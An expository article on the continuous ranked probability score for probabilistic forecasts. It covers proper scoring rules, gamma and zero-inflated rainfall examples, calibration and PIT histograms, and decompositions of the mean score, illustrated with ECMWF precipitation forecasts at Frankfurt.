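# The continuous ranked probability score for gamma and zero-inflated forecasts

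## What the CRPS measures

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how well a probability forecast of a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the flow of a river, matched the value that occurred. It is a kind of distance between the forecast, which is a probability distribution, and the outcome, which is a single number, so lower is better. Weather forecasters use it to compare forecasting systems, and hydrologists and economists have since adopted it. Matheson and Winkler (1976), in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, proposed it as one of a family of rules for getting honest probability judgements from experts. Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, later placed it within a general theory of such rules.

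### A rainfall forecast as a distribution

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of no rain tomorrow and expects about 3 mm if it does rain, give or take a couple of millimetres. Then 5 mm falls. This forecast is hard to call right or wrong, because it gave some probability to every amount and there is only one outcome to compare it with.

The *distribution function* F fully describes the forecast. F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less, and it rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. Where F rises smoothly, its slope is the *density* f(x), and the area under the density between two amounts is the probability that the outcome falls between them. Where F jumps, a single value has positive probability, called a *point mass*. Rainfall forecasts have a point mass at zero because many days have no rain, whereas the probability of exactly 3 mm, without rounding, is zero.

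For the amount on a wet day a common choice is the *gamma distribution*, a right-skewed distribution on the positive numbers. It has a shape α and a rate β, and its density is

g(x) = β^α x^(α−1) e^(−βx) / Γ(α), for x > 0,

where Γ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to non-integers. The mean is α/β and the variance α/β². The rate only sets the units: doubling β halves every amount. The shape governs the form of the curve. Below α = 1 the density grows without limit near zero, at α = 1 it is the exponential distribution, and above 1 it has a peak at (α − 1)/β. The standard deviation is 1/√α of the mean, so a large shape gives a narrow and nearly symmetric curve.

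The wet-day part of the example could be a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 2/3 per millimetre, which has a mean of 3 mm and a standard deviation of about 2.1 mm. Its distribution function has a simple closed form, G(x) = 1 − (1 + 2x/3)e^(−2x/3). For most shapes, G needs the incomplete gamma function, which statistical software supplies. The whole forecast is F(x) = 0.4 + 0.6 G(x) for x ≥ 0, and F(x) = 0 for x < 0.

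### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* is any function S(F, y) that assigns a number to a forecast F and an outcome y. Under many plausible scoring rules, forecasters can improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. A scoring rule is *proper* if, for a forecaster who believes that the outcome follows the distribution Q, reporting Q gives the best expected score. It is *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. Propriety matters just as much when no one is choosing what to report, such as when an agency ranks several computer models by average score, because an improper rule can rank a worse model first.

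Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in a technical report with the same title as their later article, give a good example of a score that rewards forecasters for hiding their uncertainty. The score is the average squared distance between the outcome y and a random draw X from the forecast, E(X − y)². Its expected value is the variance of the forecast, plus the variance of the outcome, plus the squared difference between their means. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting the mean of the outcome with complete certainty, however unsure they are, because this makes the first and third terms zero.

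Gneiting and Raftery trace the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised the proper rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956, Hendrickson and Buehler extended the result to distributions with densities in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery completed it in 2007. The theorem concerns an honest forecaster's expected score as a function of the distribution they believe. If lower scores are better, a rule is proper exactly when this function is concave and the scores of each forecast F form a tangent to it at F.

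The *logarithmic score*, which Good proposed, is −log f(y), where y is the outcome and f is the forecast density, or the forecast probability if the outcome is discrete. It is strictly proper, and choosing a model's parameters to minimise its total over past data is maximum likelihood estimation.

The logarithmic score depends on the forecast only through its density at the value that occurred, and people disagree about whether this is desirable. Bernardo (1979) argued that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's final conclusions, and he showed that under regularity conditions the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule of this kind. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, the research report behind their article, had earlier called such rules somewhat deficient because they give no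 credit for probability placed close to the outcome. A forecaster who was nearly right can score as badly as one who was far off. Their view seems better for a quantity like rainfall, where 4.8 mm and 5 mm have much the same consequences.

A rainfall forecast with a point mass at zero has no ordinary density there, and a score that mixes probabilities at zero with densities elsewhere needs some care. If forecasters must use ordinary densities for data with many repeated values, the logarithmic score rewards tall, artificial spikes at those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a prediction competition in 2005. To avoid the problem, they define the score from the distribution function, which exists for every forecast, with or without jumps.

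### A yes-or-no forecast at every threshold

At a threshold of 2 mm, for example, the rainfall forecast gives a probability of F(2) = 0.63 to the event "2 mm or less". The *Brier score*, which Brier proposed in 1950, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Since 5 mm fell, the event did not happen, and the Brier score at this threshold is 0.63², or about 0.40. At 10 mm, the forecast probability was 0.994 and the event happened, so the penalty is almost zero.

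The Brier score is strictly proper. If the forecaster believes the probability is p but states r, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²,

which is smallest at r = p.

Matheson and Winkler imagined an experimenter who pays a subject by such a rule at a threshold the subject does not know. The only safe course is then to be honest at every threshold. The payment would still depend on the luck of the threshold, and to remove that luck they integrated over all of them. With the Brier score in this construction, and every threshold weighted equally, the result is the CRPS:

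CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where x runs over all real numbers and 1{x ≥ y} is a step function, equal to 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. The step is what the distribution function of a perfect forecast would have been. The score adds up the squared gap between the forecast's curve and this step. In a footnote to the 1973 report its authors credited a colleague, Brown, with an apparently equivalent rule, which he had reached by a different approach.

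The word "ranked" comes from an older score for ordered categories. Suppose the categories are dry, light rain and heavy rain, and heavy rain falls. One forecaster was certain of a dry day and another was certain of light rain. The Brier score for categories, which sums the squared errors of the three probabilities, is 2 for both. The *ranked probability score* sums the squared errors of the cumulative probabilities, added up from the lowest category. It is 2 for the forecaster who predicted a dry day and 1 for the one who predicted light rain. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of the scoringrules software package, motivates the score with a similar example. The CRPS is the limit of the ranked probability score as the number of categories goes to infinity and their width goes to zero.

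F has no units and dx is in millimetres, so the CRPS is in millimetres. Measuring everything in inches would divide it by 25.4. If the forecast is a single value m, F is also a step, so the squared gap is 1 between m and y and 0 elsewhere, and the CRPS is the absolute error, |m − y|.

The CRPS puts probabilistic and single-valued forecasts on the same scale. *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables* (Laio and Tamea, 2007) compares the two for hourly flow in the Tanaro, a river in north-west Italy, during a flood in November 2002. One hour ahead, the best single-valued forecast had an average CRPS of 10.1 cubic metres per second and the best probabilistic forecast 7.7. Six hours ahead, the best single-valued forecast scored 31.1 and the best probabilistic forecast 23.6. The test covers one flood on one river, so the size of the probabilistic forecasts'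 advantage may not carry over to other rivers.

### Two draws from the forecast

The CRPS also has a form without any thresholds. Let X and X' be two independent draws from F. If F has a finite mean, then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X'|.

The proof needs only one observation. For any numbers a and b, the steps 1{x ≥ a} and 1{x ≥ b} differ exactly when x lies between a and b, so

|a − b| = ∫ (1{x ≥ a} − 1{x ≥ b})² dx.

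Write s for the step at the outcome, 1{x ≥ y}. Put X for a and y for b, expand the square and average over X. A step equals its own square, and the average of 1{x ≥ X} is F(x), so

E|X − y| = ∫ (F − 2Fs + s) dx.

Putting X and X' for a and b gives, in the same way,

E|X − X'| = ∫ 2F(1 − F) dx.

Let F be the cumulative distribution function of a forecast with finite mean, y the observation, and s the step function that is 0 for x < y and 1 for x ≥ y. If X and X′ are independent draws from F, then E|X − y| is ∫ (F − 2Fs + s) dx and half of E|X − X′| is ∫ (F − F²) dx. Subtracting the second from the first leaves ∫ (F² − 2Fs + s) dx. Since s = s², this equals ∫ (F − s)² dx, which is the CRPS.

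E|X − y| is the average distance from the forecast's draws to the outcome. On its own it would be an improper score, for much the same reason as the squared distance. Suppose a forecaster believes the outcome follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 mm. Reporting that distribution gives an expected distance of 1 mm, while reporting its median, 0.69 mm, with complete certainty gives 0.69 mm, so the forecaster gets a better expected score by being overconfident. Subtracting half of E|X − X'|, the *mean difference* of the forecast, corrects this. The mean difference is 1 mm for the exponential and zero for the single value, so the honest report now has an expected score of 0.5 mm and the overconfident one still has 0.69 mm. The subtraction is exactly large enough to make honest reporting the best strategy, so the score can reward sharpness (concentrated forecasts) without rewarding false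 confidence at the expense of calibration (agreement between forecasts and outcomes).

The finite-mean condition matters because with a very heavy tail both expectations are infinite and their difference is undefined, although the integral over thresholds may still be finite. Gneiting and Raftery state that the CRPS is proper for all distributions on the real line but strictly proper only among those with a finite mean. If the outcome has an infinite mean, every forecast has an infinite expected score, so the true distribution scores no better than any other. Gamma distributions always have finite means, so the problem does not arise for them.

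### An integral of quantile losses

It is also possible to slice the forecast by probability instead of by amount. For a level τ between 0 and 1, the *quantile* q(τ) is the amount that the outcome stays at or below with forecast probability τ. The *quantile loss* at that level is

2τ(y − q(τ)) if the outcome is above the quantile, and
2(1 − τ)(q(τ) − y) if it is below.

Integrated over all τ from 0 to 1, this loss equals the CRPS.

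Laio and Tamea arrived at this form from flood protection. A manager who chooses a water level to protect against pays a cost c for each unit of height, and suffers a loss l for each unit by which the river exceeds the chosen level. The cheapest choice in expectation is the forecast quantile at τ = 1 − c/l. If flooding costs ten times as much as protection, that is the 90% quantile. The quantile loss is, up to rescaling, what the manager ends up paying beyond the cost of perfect foresight. The proof substitutes τ = F(x), which turns the integral of the losses into

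∫ 2(s − F)(x − y) f(x) dx,

and then integrates by parts, which gives ∫ (s − F)² dx. This derivation assumes a density, but the identity holds for forecasts with jumps as well.

The CRPS is an average over managers with every possible ratio of cost to loss, all equally weighted. Laio and Tamea regard this as a weakness because ratios above one half get half of the weight but are unrealistic in hydrology, where floods cost much more than precautions. They prefer to plot the expected cost against the ratio rather than rely on one number. Their objection is fair where users' costs are known but weaker where a forecast serves many users, though even then equal weights are a convention.

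Matheson and Winkler built scoring rules in two ways, from thresholds and from the newsboy problem, in which a seller must decide how many papers to order before knowing the demand. They described the two families as "completely different", and in general they are, because each allows its own choice of payoff and weights. But with uniform weights, the threshold family with the Brier score and the newsboy family with the quantile loss both give the CRPS. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, graph the score by threshold or by quantile to show where in its range a forecast does well or badly.

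### How the score varies with the outcome

For a quantity that cannot be negative, F is zero below zero and the definition splits at the outcome:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫₀^y F² dx + ∫_y^∞ (1 − F)² dx.

At y = 0 only the integral of (1 − F)² remains, now over the whole positive axis. Moving the outcome from 0 to y replaces (1 − F)² by F² between those two points, and F² − (1 − F)² = 2F − 1. Hence

CRPS(F, y) = CRPS(F, 0) + ∫₀^y (2F(x) − 1) dx.

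The score for any outcome is thus the score for a zero outcome plus a correction that needs only the area under F. The slope of the score in y is 2F(y) − 1, which is negative when F(y) is below one half and positive when it is above. For a fixed forecast, the score is therefore lowest when the outcome is the forecast median. The slope always lies between −1 and 1, so moving the outcome one millimetre further from the median adds at most one millimetre to the score.

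The exponential distribution with mean 1 allows a complete calculation by hand. Here F(x) = 1 − e^(−x), so CRPS(F, 0) is the integral of e^(−2x) from zero to infinity, which is ½. The correction is the integral of 1 − 2e^(−x) from 0 to y, which is y − 2(1 − e^(−y)). Together,

CRPS(F, y) = y − 2(1 − e^(−y)) + ½,

which agrees with the general exponential formula that Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, list for their software. If the mean is μ instead of 1, one divides y by μ, applies the formula and multiplies the result by μ. The logarithmic score of the same forecast is simply y.

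| Outcome | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.69 (the median) | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 1 (the mean) | 0.24 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 3 |

The logarithmic score is lowest where the forecast density peaks, and the CRPS is lowest at the forecast median. The CRPS is positive even there, because the forecast also gives probability to other values. Jordan and colleagues plot both scores for a gamma forecast with shape 2 and mean 3, the same distribution as the wet-day part of the rainfall example. Its density peaks at 1.5 and its median is about 2.5. As the outcome approaches zero, the density also approaches zero and the logarithmic score grows without limit, while the CRPS rises only from 0.45 at the median to 1.875 at zero.

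Including the 40% chance of a dry day, the median of the rainfall forecast drops to about 1.1 mm. The identity gives a score of 0.54 mm if that amount falls, 0.68 mm if the day is dry and 2.42 mm for the 5 mm that did fall. A single-value forecast of 1.8 mm, the mean of the same distribution, would have scored 3.2 mm. If the forecaster had put the chance of a dry day above one half, the median would have been zero, and the forecast would have received its lowest, and so best, score on a dry day.

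## How the score rewards calibration and sharpness

If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about thirty of them. *Calibration* extends this requirement from single events to whole distributions, so the outcomes should behave like random draws from the forecasts. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the forecast distributions are and, unlike calibration, doesn't depend on the outcomes.

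Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argued that forecasters should make their distributions as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Sharpness alone is worth little, since a forecast of exactly 3 mm is perfectly sharp and almost always wrong. A *climatological* forecast, which gives the same long-run distribution of rainfall every day, is calibrated but doesn't help with planning for a particular day. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, point out that proper scores such as the CRPS assess both properties at once. Because a score is a single number, it has to trade off one against the other, and a short formula for the expected score shows how.

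### Degrees of calibration

Suppose that each day's outcome is drawn at random from a true distribution Q, and that the forecaster issues a distribution F. An *ideal* forecaster issues F = Q every day. Calibration requires less than this, and there are several weaker standards.

*Auto-calibration*, the strictest of these forms of calibration, requires outcomes to follow F on the days when the forecaster issues the distribution F. The ideal and climatological forecasters both meet this standard. It is hard to check because the same distribution rarely comes up twice. *Threshold calibration* applies to one threshold at a time. For example, among all days with a forecast probability of 30% for 2 mm or less, 30% have 2 mm or less.

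*Marginal calibration* is a very weak standard because it only requires the average of the forecast distributions to match the long-run distribution of outcomes. Suppose the true distribution each day is normal with variance 1 and a mean μ that is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Gneiting and colleagues describe a forecaster who gets the sign of the mean wrong every day, issuing a normal distribution with mean −μ and variance 1. This forecaster is marginally calibrated because μ and −μ are equally likely, so the errors cancel in the average.

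### The probability integral transform

The usual check of calibration uses the *probability integral transform* (PIT), F(y), which is the forecast probability of a value no larger than the outcome y. In the rainfall example, where 5 mm fell, the PIT is 0.91.

If F is continuous and the outcome really follows F, the PIT is uniform between 0 and 1, because F(Y) is at most p exactly when Y is at or below the p-quantile of F, which has probability p. A histogram of the PIT over many days should therefore be flat, and forecasters who achieve this are called *probabilistically calibrated*. Forecasts that are too narrow give a U-shaped histogram, because too many outcomes land in the tails, while forecasts that are too wide give a hump in the middle.

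A wrong forecast mean tilts the PIT histogram. Suppose the true distribution is exponential with mean 1 and the forecast is exponential with mean m. The probability that the PIT is at most z is then 1 − (1 − z)^m. With m = 2, 75% of the PIT values are below 0.5 and 1% are above 0.9. With m = 0.5, 29% are below 0.5 and 32% are above 0.9.

A point mass at zero breaks the argument for uniformity. In the rainfall example every dry day has a PIT of F(0) = 0.4 and no day can have a lower one, so even a perfect forecast would give a histogram with a gap and a spike. The remedy is to spread the spike over the gap at random. Let F(y−) be the value of F just below y, and U a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The randomised PIT is

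Z = F(y−) + U (F(y) − F(y−)).

On a wet day F has no jump at y, and Z is the ordinary PIT. On a dry day Z = 0.4U, which is uniform between 0 and 0.4. If the forecast is right, dry days have probability 0.4 and fill the range up to 0.4 evenly, while wet days fill the rest. If instead 60% of days are dry and the wet-day part of the forecast is right, the histogram has a height of 1.5 to the left of 0.4 and 0.67 to the right, instead of the correct height of 1. Randomising adds some noise, so two people checking the same forecasts will get slightly different histograms.

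A flat histogram does not prove the forecasts are good. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days on which the true distribution was normal with a varying mean μ, as above, and compared four forecasters. One was ideal and one was climatological. A third, the "unfocused" forecaster, mixed the true distribution in equal parts with a copy shifted by one unit, up or down at random. The fourth, based on an example by Hamill, assigned each day's forecast at random to one of three students. The first student always shifted the true distribution up by half a unit, the second always shifted it down by the same amount, and the third had the right mean but too large a variance.

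All four forecasters had essentially flat PIT histograms. For Hamill's forecaster, the distribution function of the PIT differs from the uniform distribution function by at most 0.0032, even though every forecast is wrong. The expected CRPS easily distinguishes the four forecasters, and it has an exact formula for normal distributions and their mixtures.

| Forecaster | Forecast (mean, variance) | Expected CRPS |
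|---|---|---|
| Ideal | μ, 1 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | μ + ½, 1; or μ − ½, 1; or μ, 1.69 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | equal mixture of μ, 1 and μ ± 1, 1 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 0, 2 | 0.80 |

The forecaster with the wrong sign would score 1.39. The climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated but still scores worse than two forecasters who are not, because those two know roughly what each day will be like, and under the CRPS this more than makes up for their errors.

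### Expected score and regret

At a threshold x, the forecast gives probability F(x) to an event whose true probability is Q(x). The expected Brier score there is Q(x)(1 − Q(x)) + (F(x) − Q(x))², by the identity for yes-or-no forecasts. Integrating over all thresholds gives

E CRPS(F, Y) = ∫ Q(1 − Q) dx + ∫ (F − Q)² dx.

The integral of Q(1 − Q) is the expected score of the true distribution. It equals half the mean difference of Q, and a forecaster can avoid it only by knowing more than Q. The integral of (F − Q)² is the *regret*, the extra score from issuing F instead of Q.

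The score is strictly proper because the regret is never negative and is zero only if F and Q are the same. If F and Q differ at some x, they also differ just to the right of x, because distribution functions are continuous from the right, so the integral over that stretch is positive. Strict propriety also requires the unavoidable part to be finite, which a finite mean ensures.

More generally, Gneiting and Raftery define an entropy for every proper score, which is the expected score of the truth, and a divergence, which is the regret. For most scores, the divergence changes if the forecast and the truth are swapped, but the CRPS divergence stays the same because (F − Q)² = (Q − F)². They cite a 1971 result by Savage that, for a yes-or-no event, a symmetric divergence must be a multiple of the squared difference between the two probabilities, as it is for the Brier score.

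If a forecaster is auto-calibrated, outcomes on days with forecast F have distribution Q = F. The identity then gives zero regret and an expected score of ∫ F(1 − F) dx, which is half the mean difference of the forecast. Ranking auto-calibrated forecasters by CRPS is therefore the same as ranking them by sharpness, with spread measured by the mean difference.

Gneiting and colleagues' sharpness principle is the conjecture that maximising sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to being ideal, or at least that a sufficiently calibrated forecaster is never sharper than the ideal one. They showed that marginal or probabilistic calibration alone is not sufficient. Auto-calibration is sufficient if sharpness is measured by the average mean difference. The expected score of both an auto-calibrated forecaster and the ideal one is half their average mean difference, and the ideal forecaster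 has the best expected score, so the auto-calibrated forecaster cannot be sharper on average. It can still be sharper than the ideal one on some individual days.

### A forecast with the wrong mean

With an exponential truth of mean 1 and an exponential forecast of mean m, the gap F − Q is e^(−x) − e^(−x/m). Squaring and integrating gives

regret = ½ + m/2 − 2m/(m + 1) = (m − 1)² / (2(m + 1)).

The unavoidable part of the expected score is ½. A forecast with double the true mean has a regret of 0.167 and one with half the true mean 0.083. The CRPS penalises the overestimate twice as much because it measures error in millimetres, and 2 mm is further than 0.5 mm from the true mean of 1 mm. The logarithmic score, which uses ratios of densities, penalises the underestimate more. Its regret here is log m + 1/m − 1, or 0.19 for the doubled mean and 0.31 for the halved one. Small errors add very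 little to the CRPS. A mean 10% too high has a regret of 0.0024, which is half a percent of the unavoidable score.

In the formula E|X − y| − ½E|X − X'|, a wider forecast increases the subtracted term, but it also puts the draws further from the outcome on average, so the subtraction need not reward vagueness. In the same example, the average distance E|X − Y| is (m² + 1)/(m + 1), and the subtracted term is m/2.

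| Forecast mean | Average distance to outcome | Half the mean difference | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.25 | 0.583 |
| 1 (true) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.667 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2 | 1.4 |

Raising the forecast mean from the true value of 1 to 2 increases the average distance between forecast and outcome by 0.667, but increases the subtracted spread term by only 0.5. Lowering the mean to 0.5 reduces the distance by 0.167 and the spread term by 0.25. Both changes therefore worsen the expected score. At the true mean, the two terms change at the same rate, so a small move in either direction gains nothing. For any forecast F and true distribution Q, the regret is the average distance minus half the mean difference of F minus half the mean difference of Q. It cannot be negative, so no forecast has a lower expected score than Q itself.

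### The value of knowing more

Now suppose the true mean is 1 mm on half of all days and 3 mm on the other half. A forecaster who knows which kind of day is coming issues the right exponential distribution each time. The expected scores are 0.5 and 1.5, or 1.0 on average.

Another forecaster cannot tell the days apart and always issues the equal mixture of the two distributions. This is the climatological forecast, so it is calibrated too. Its probability of exceeding an amount x is S(x) = ½(e^(−x) + e^(−x/3)), and its expected score is ∫ S(1 − S) dx = 2 − 0.875 = 1.125 mm. Knowing the kind of day therefore improves the expected score by 0.125 mm. The mixture's regret is also 0.125 mm on each kind of day, because the mixture lies halfway between the two true distributions.

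Imitating the well-informed forecaster's sharpness without having the information makes the second forecaster's score worse. Suppose the second forecaster issues an exponential distribution with mean 2 every day. This has the right overall mean, and half its mean difference is 1.0, equal to the average for the well-informed forecaster. But its regret is 0.167 on the 1 mm days and 0.1 on the 3 mm days, so the average score rises to 1.133.

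### Splitting an observed mean score

With real forecasts the true distributions are unknown, but a mean score over many days can still be split into interpretable parts. Murphy did this for the Brier score in 1973, and Siegert later described his method as a general recipe. First, recalibrate the forecasts, by replacing each one with the distribution of outcomes that actually goes with it. Then compute three mean scores: S for the original forecasts, S_c for the recalibrated ones, and S_r for a reference forecast that is the overall distribution of outcomes every time. The identity

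S = (S − S_c) − (S_r − S_c) + S_r

splits the score into *miscalibration*, minus *discrimination*, plus *uncertainty*. Miscalibration is what recalibrating would save. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts are than the reference, so more of it is good. Uncertainty describes the difficulty of the problem and depends only on the outcomes.

In the example with two kinds of day, where the true distributions are known, the parts are exact. The uncertainty is 1.125.

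| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the kind of day | 0 | 0.125 | 1.000 |
| Always the mixture | 0 | 0 | 1.125 |
| Always exponential with mean 2 | 0.008 | 0 | 1.133 |
| Knows the kind of day but doubles the mean | 0.333 | 0.125 | 1.333 |

The forecaster who doubles every mean has the worst score in the table. The total alone does not show that one simple correction would give this forecaster the best score.

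With real data, the difficult step is recalibrating the forecasts. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways to do it. Candille and Talagrand (2005) applied the definition literally and grouped days with identical forecasts. This measures departures from auto-calibration, which is the ideal. But if every forecast is different, as is usual, each group contains a single day, the "recalibrated" forecast is the outcome itself, and S_c is zero. The whole score then counts as miscalibration, which makes the method useless.

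Hersbach's method of 2000 avoids grouping. He designed it for *ensembles*, sets of m equally likely values that come from running a weather model m times with slightly different starting conditions. Sort the values. Between the value in position k and the next one up, the forecast distribution function is p = k/m. Let a be the length of the part of this gap that lies below the outcome and b the length of the part above it. The gap contributes ap² + b(1 − p)² to the CRPS. Now average a and b over all days, write g for the average width a + b, and let o = b/g. This o is roughly how often the outcome fell below the gap, with wide gaps counting for more. The average contribution is

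g(p − o)² + g o(1 − o),

which is the identity for the expected score again, with the observed frequency o instead of the true probability. Adding up the terms g(p − o)² gives the miscalibration. Outcomes outside the range of the ensemble need two extra terms, and discrimination is whatever is left over.

The method is fast and popular, but it has awkward properties. Leutbecher (2016), in *Ensemble Verification II*, a training handout from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), notes that the CRPS of two combined samples is the weighted average of their separate scores, but the components do not average this way and must be recomputed from the averaged lengths. He also notes that the miscalibration term is related but not identical to the rank histogram, which counts how often the outcome falls in each gap and is the ensemble version of the PIT histogram.

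Hersbach's method also shares the weakness of that histogram, because opposite errors on different days can cancel. In an example that Arnold and colleagues take from Candille and Talagrand, the forecast is uniform on (−1, 0) or on (0, 1) with equal probability. Outcomes tend to be farther from zero than forecast, which means lower on (−1, 0) and higher on (0, 1). These errors cancel, so the PIT is exactly uniform. The expected score of 1/6 includes a regret of 1/30, but Hersbach's miscalibration term is zero.

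Hersbach's discrimination term can even be negative. Arnold and colleagues show this with a forecaster who alternates between two forecasts. The first gives equal chances to 1 and 2, and is always followed by an outcome of 3. The second gives equal chances to 0 and 3, and is always followed by an outcome of 0. The mean CRPS is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.75. A slightly modified version of Hersbach's method, which Arnold and colleagues prefer, gives a miscalibration of 0.125 and a discrimination of −0.125, even though anyone who knows which outcome follows each forecast could predict the outcome perfectly.

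Another approach is to recalibrate the probabilities separately at every threshold, or the quantiles at every level, and integrate the results. Neither part can then be negative. However, the recalibrated probabilities at different thresholds may not form a valid distribution function, which can never decrease. In the example just given, one forecast's recalibrated probabilities fall from 1 to ½ as the amount increases.

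Arnold and colleagues propose recalibrating whole distributions under an order constraint. One forecast counts as higher than another if its probability of exceeding each amount is at least as large. Their method finds the recalibrated distributions with the lowest mean CRPS on the data, subject to the rule that a higher forecast never gets a lower distribution. The parts of the resulting score decomposition are all non-negative, and the miscalibration part is always at least as large as the one from thresholds or quantiles and at most as large as Candille and Talagrand's.

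The method's weakness is that many pairs of forecasts cannot be ordered, because their distribution functions cross. Two gamma distributions cross whenever one has both the larger shape and the larger rate. If few pairs are comparable, the constraint has little effect and the method approaches the useless result of Candille and Talagrand. Since many crossings are far out in the tails, Arnold and colleagues cut the distributions off beyond the range of the data, at points where this changes the mean score by less than a thousandth. The published version, *Decompositions of the mean crps* (2024), reports that this raised the share of comparable pairs from zero to about 90% or more for a set of normal forecasts with varying means and variances.

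### Rainfall at Frankfurt

The choice of method matters in practice. Arnold and colleagues decomposed the CRPS of the 52-member ECMWF ensemble's one-day-ahead forecasts of 24-hour precipitation at Frankfurt Airport in 2015 and 2016. The mean CRPS was 0.75 mm and the uncertainty was 1.21 mm. The discrimination in the table follows from these two figures and the miscalibration.

| Method | Miscalibration (mm) | Discrimination (mm) | Computing time for n forecasts grows as |
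|---|---|---|---|
| Candille and Talagrand | 0.75 | 1.21 | n |
| Order constraint | 0.34 | 0.80 | n² |
| Quantile by quantile | 0.18 | 0.64 | n² log n |
| Threshold by threshold | 0.16 | 0.62 | n² log n |
| Hersbach (modified) | 0.08 | 0.54 | n |

Miscalibration accounts for anything from a tenth of the score to all of it, depending on the method, so a figure for miscalibration means little unless the method is named. The order constraint seems the best default, because it treats each forecast as a whole and still gives a usable answer. It may take too long to compute for very large data sets, where Arnold and colleagues recommend the modified Hersbach method.

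They also compared the raw ensemble with statistically corrected versions for forecasts up to five days ahead at Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich. The raw ensemble discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated, and the corrections improved the CRPS considerably. Methods with a fixed distributional shape kept more of the discrimination than more flexible methods but were less well calibrated. Scores worsened at longer forecast horizons because discrimination fell.

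Several of the corrected forecasts had a point mass at zero and a density above it, and Arnold and colleagues work out Hersbach's miscalibration for this case. With p0 the forecast probability of zero, which may change from day to day, it is

∫₀¹ (p − o(p))² γ(p) dp.

γ(p) is the slope of the quantile function at level p, averaged over all days, in millimetres per unit of probability. The function o(p) is the proportion of days with F(y) ≤ p, with each day weighted by its slope at p. On a day with p0 = 0.4, the quantile function is flat at zero up to level 0.4, so the day has no weight at those levels. Above 0.4, a dry outcome counts towards o(p) because F(0) = 0.4 is below p. Unlike the PIT histogram, this calculation needs no randomising. If the forecast is the same every day, substituting p = F(x) turns the integral into the regret, ∫ (F − Q)² dx, where Q is the observed distribution of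 outcomes.

Raw scores from different places are also not comparable because uncertainty varies by place, and a dry town is easier to forecast than a wet one. Meteorologists often use a *skill score*, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a reference such as climatology. For the Frankfurt ensemble, with the overall distribution of outcomes as the reference, the skill score is 1 − 0.75/1.21 = 0.38. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although Murphy showed for the Brier score that the gain from dishonesty shrinks to zero as the number of independent forecasts grows.

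### Honesty and quality

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, object that rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality, and that proper scores give equal marks to forecasts of very different quality. They study how to weight experts who give probability distributions for unknown quantities, and want a score that shows whether an expert's probabilities can be trusted.

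In one of their examples, an expert gives a probability of ½ to heads on each of 100 tosses. The Brier score is ¼ per toss whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. By the regret formula, the ¼ is all uncertainty with 50 heads and all regret with 100. A rival who said "heads" every time would score ½ per toss with 50 heads and 0 with 100. Comparing forecasters on the same events measures their quality, and so does decomposing the score, but the total alone does not.

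Their rain example is harder to dismiss. Two experts each forecast rain for 1,000 days, with 100 days at each of the probabilities 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. For Expert 1, the frequencies of rain match the forecasts exactly. For Expert 2, it rains on 1 day in 100 at every probability below 50% and on 99 in 100 at every probability above. Expert 2 is badly miscalibrated but has a much better Brier score, 0.088 against 0.168 (half the figures in the article, which uses a doubled score). In the earlier preprint, *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (Nane and Cooke, 2023), it never rains for Expert 2 at probabilities below 50% and always rains at those above.

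Expert 2's miscalibration is 0.078 and Expert 1's is zero, but Expert 2's discrimination is 0.240 against Expert 1's 0.083. The objection to the score's preference for Expert 2 is strong for users who need the probabilities themselves and weak for those who only act on them. Suppose both experts forecast the same days, and a user takes precautions whenever the stated chance of rain exceeds some fixed level between 5% and 95%. The user then takes precautions on equally many days with either expert, but with Expert 2 more of those days are rainy, so fewer rainy days go without precautions. This holds even if the user takes the probabilities at face value. But an insurer who sets a price from Expert 2's stated 45%, when the true frequency is 1%, would be badly misled.

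Nane and Cooke compare the expected CRPS of two forecasts when the truth is uniform between 0 and 1. A forecast that is uniform between 0 and 0.5 scores ¼, and so does the single value 0.5. The true distribution scores 1/6, so both forecasts have a regret of 1/12. Their scores are equal because their distribution functions are equally far from the true one at every amount x, differing from it by x below 0.5 and by 1 − x above. Below 0.5, the uniform forecast's function is too high and the single value's is too low, but squaring the difference removes the sign. Nane and Cooke see the equal scores as sharpness making up for a loss of accuracy, but neither forecast gains by being wrong.

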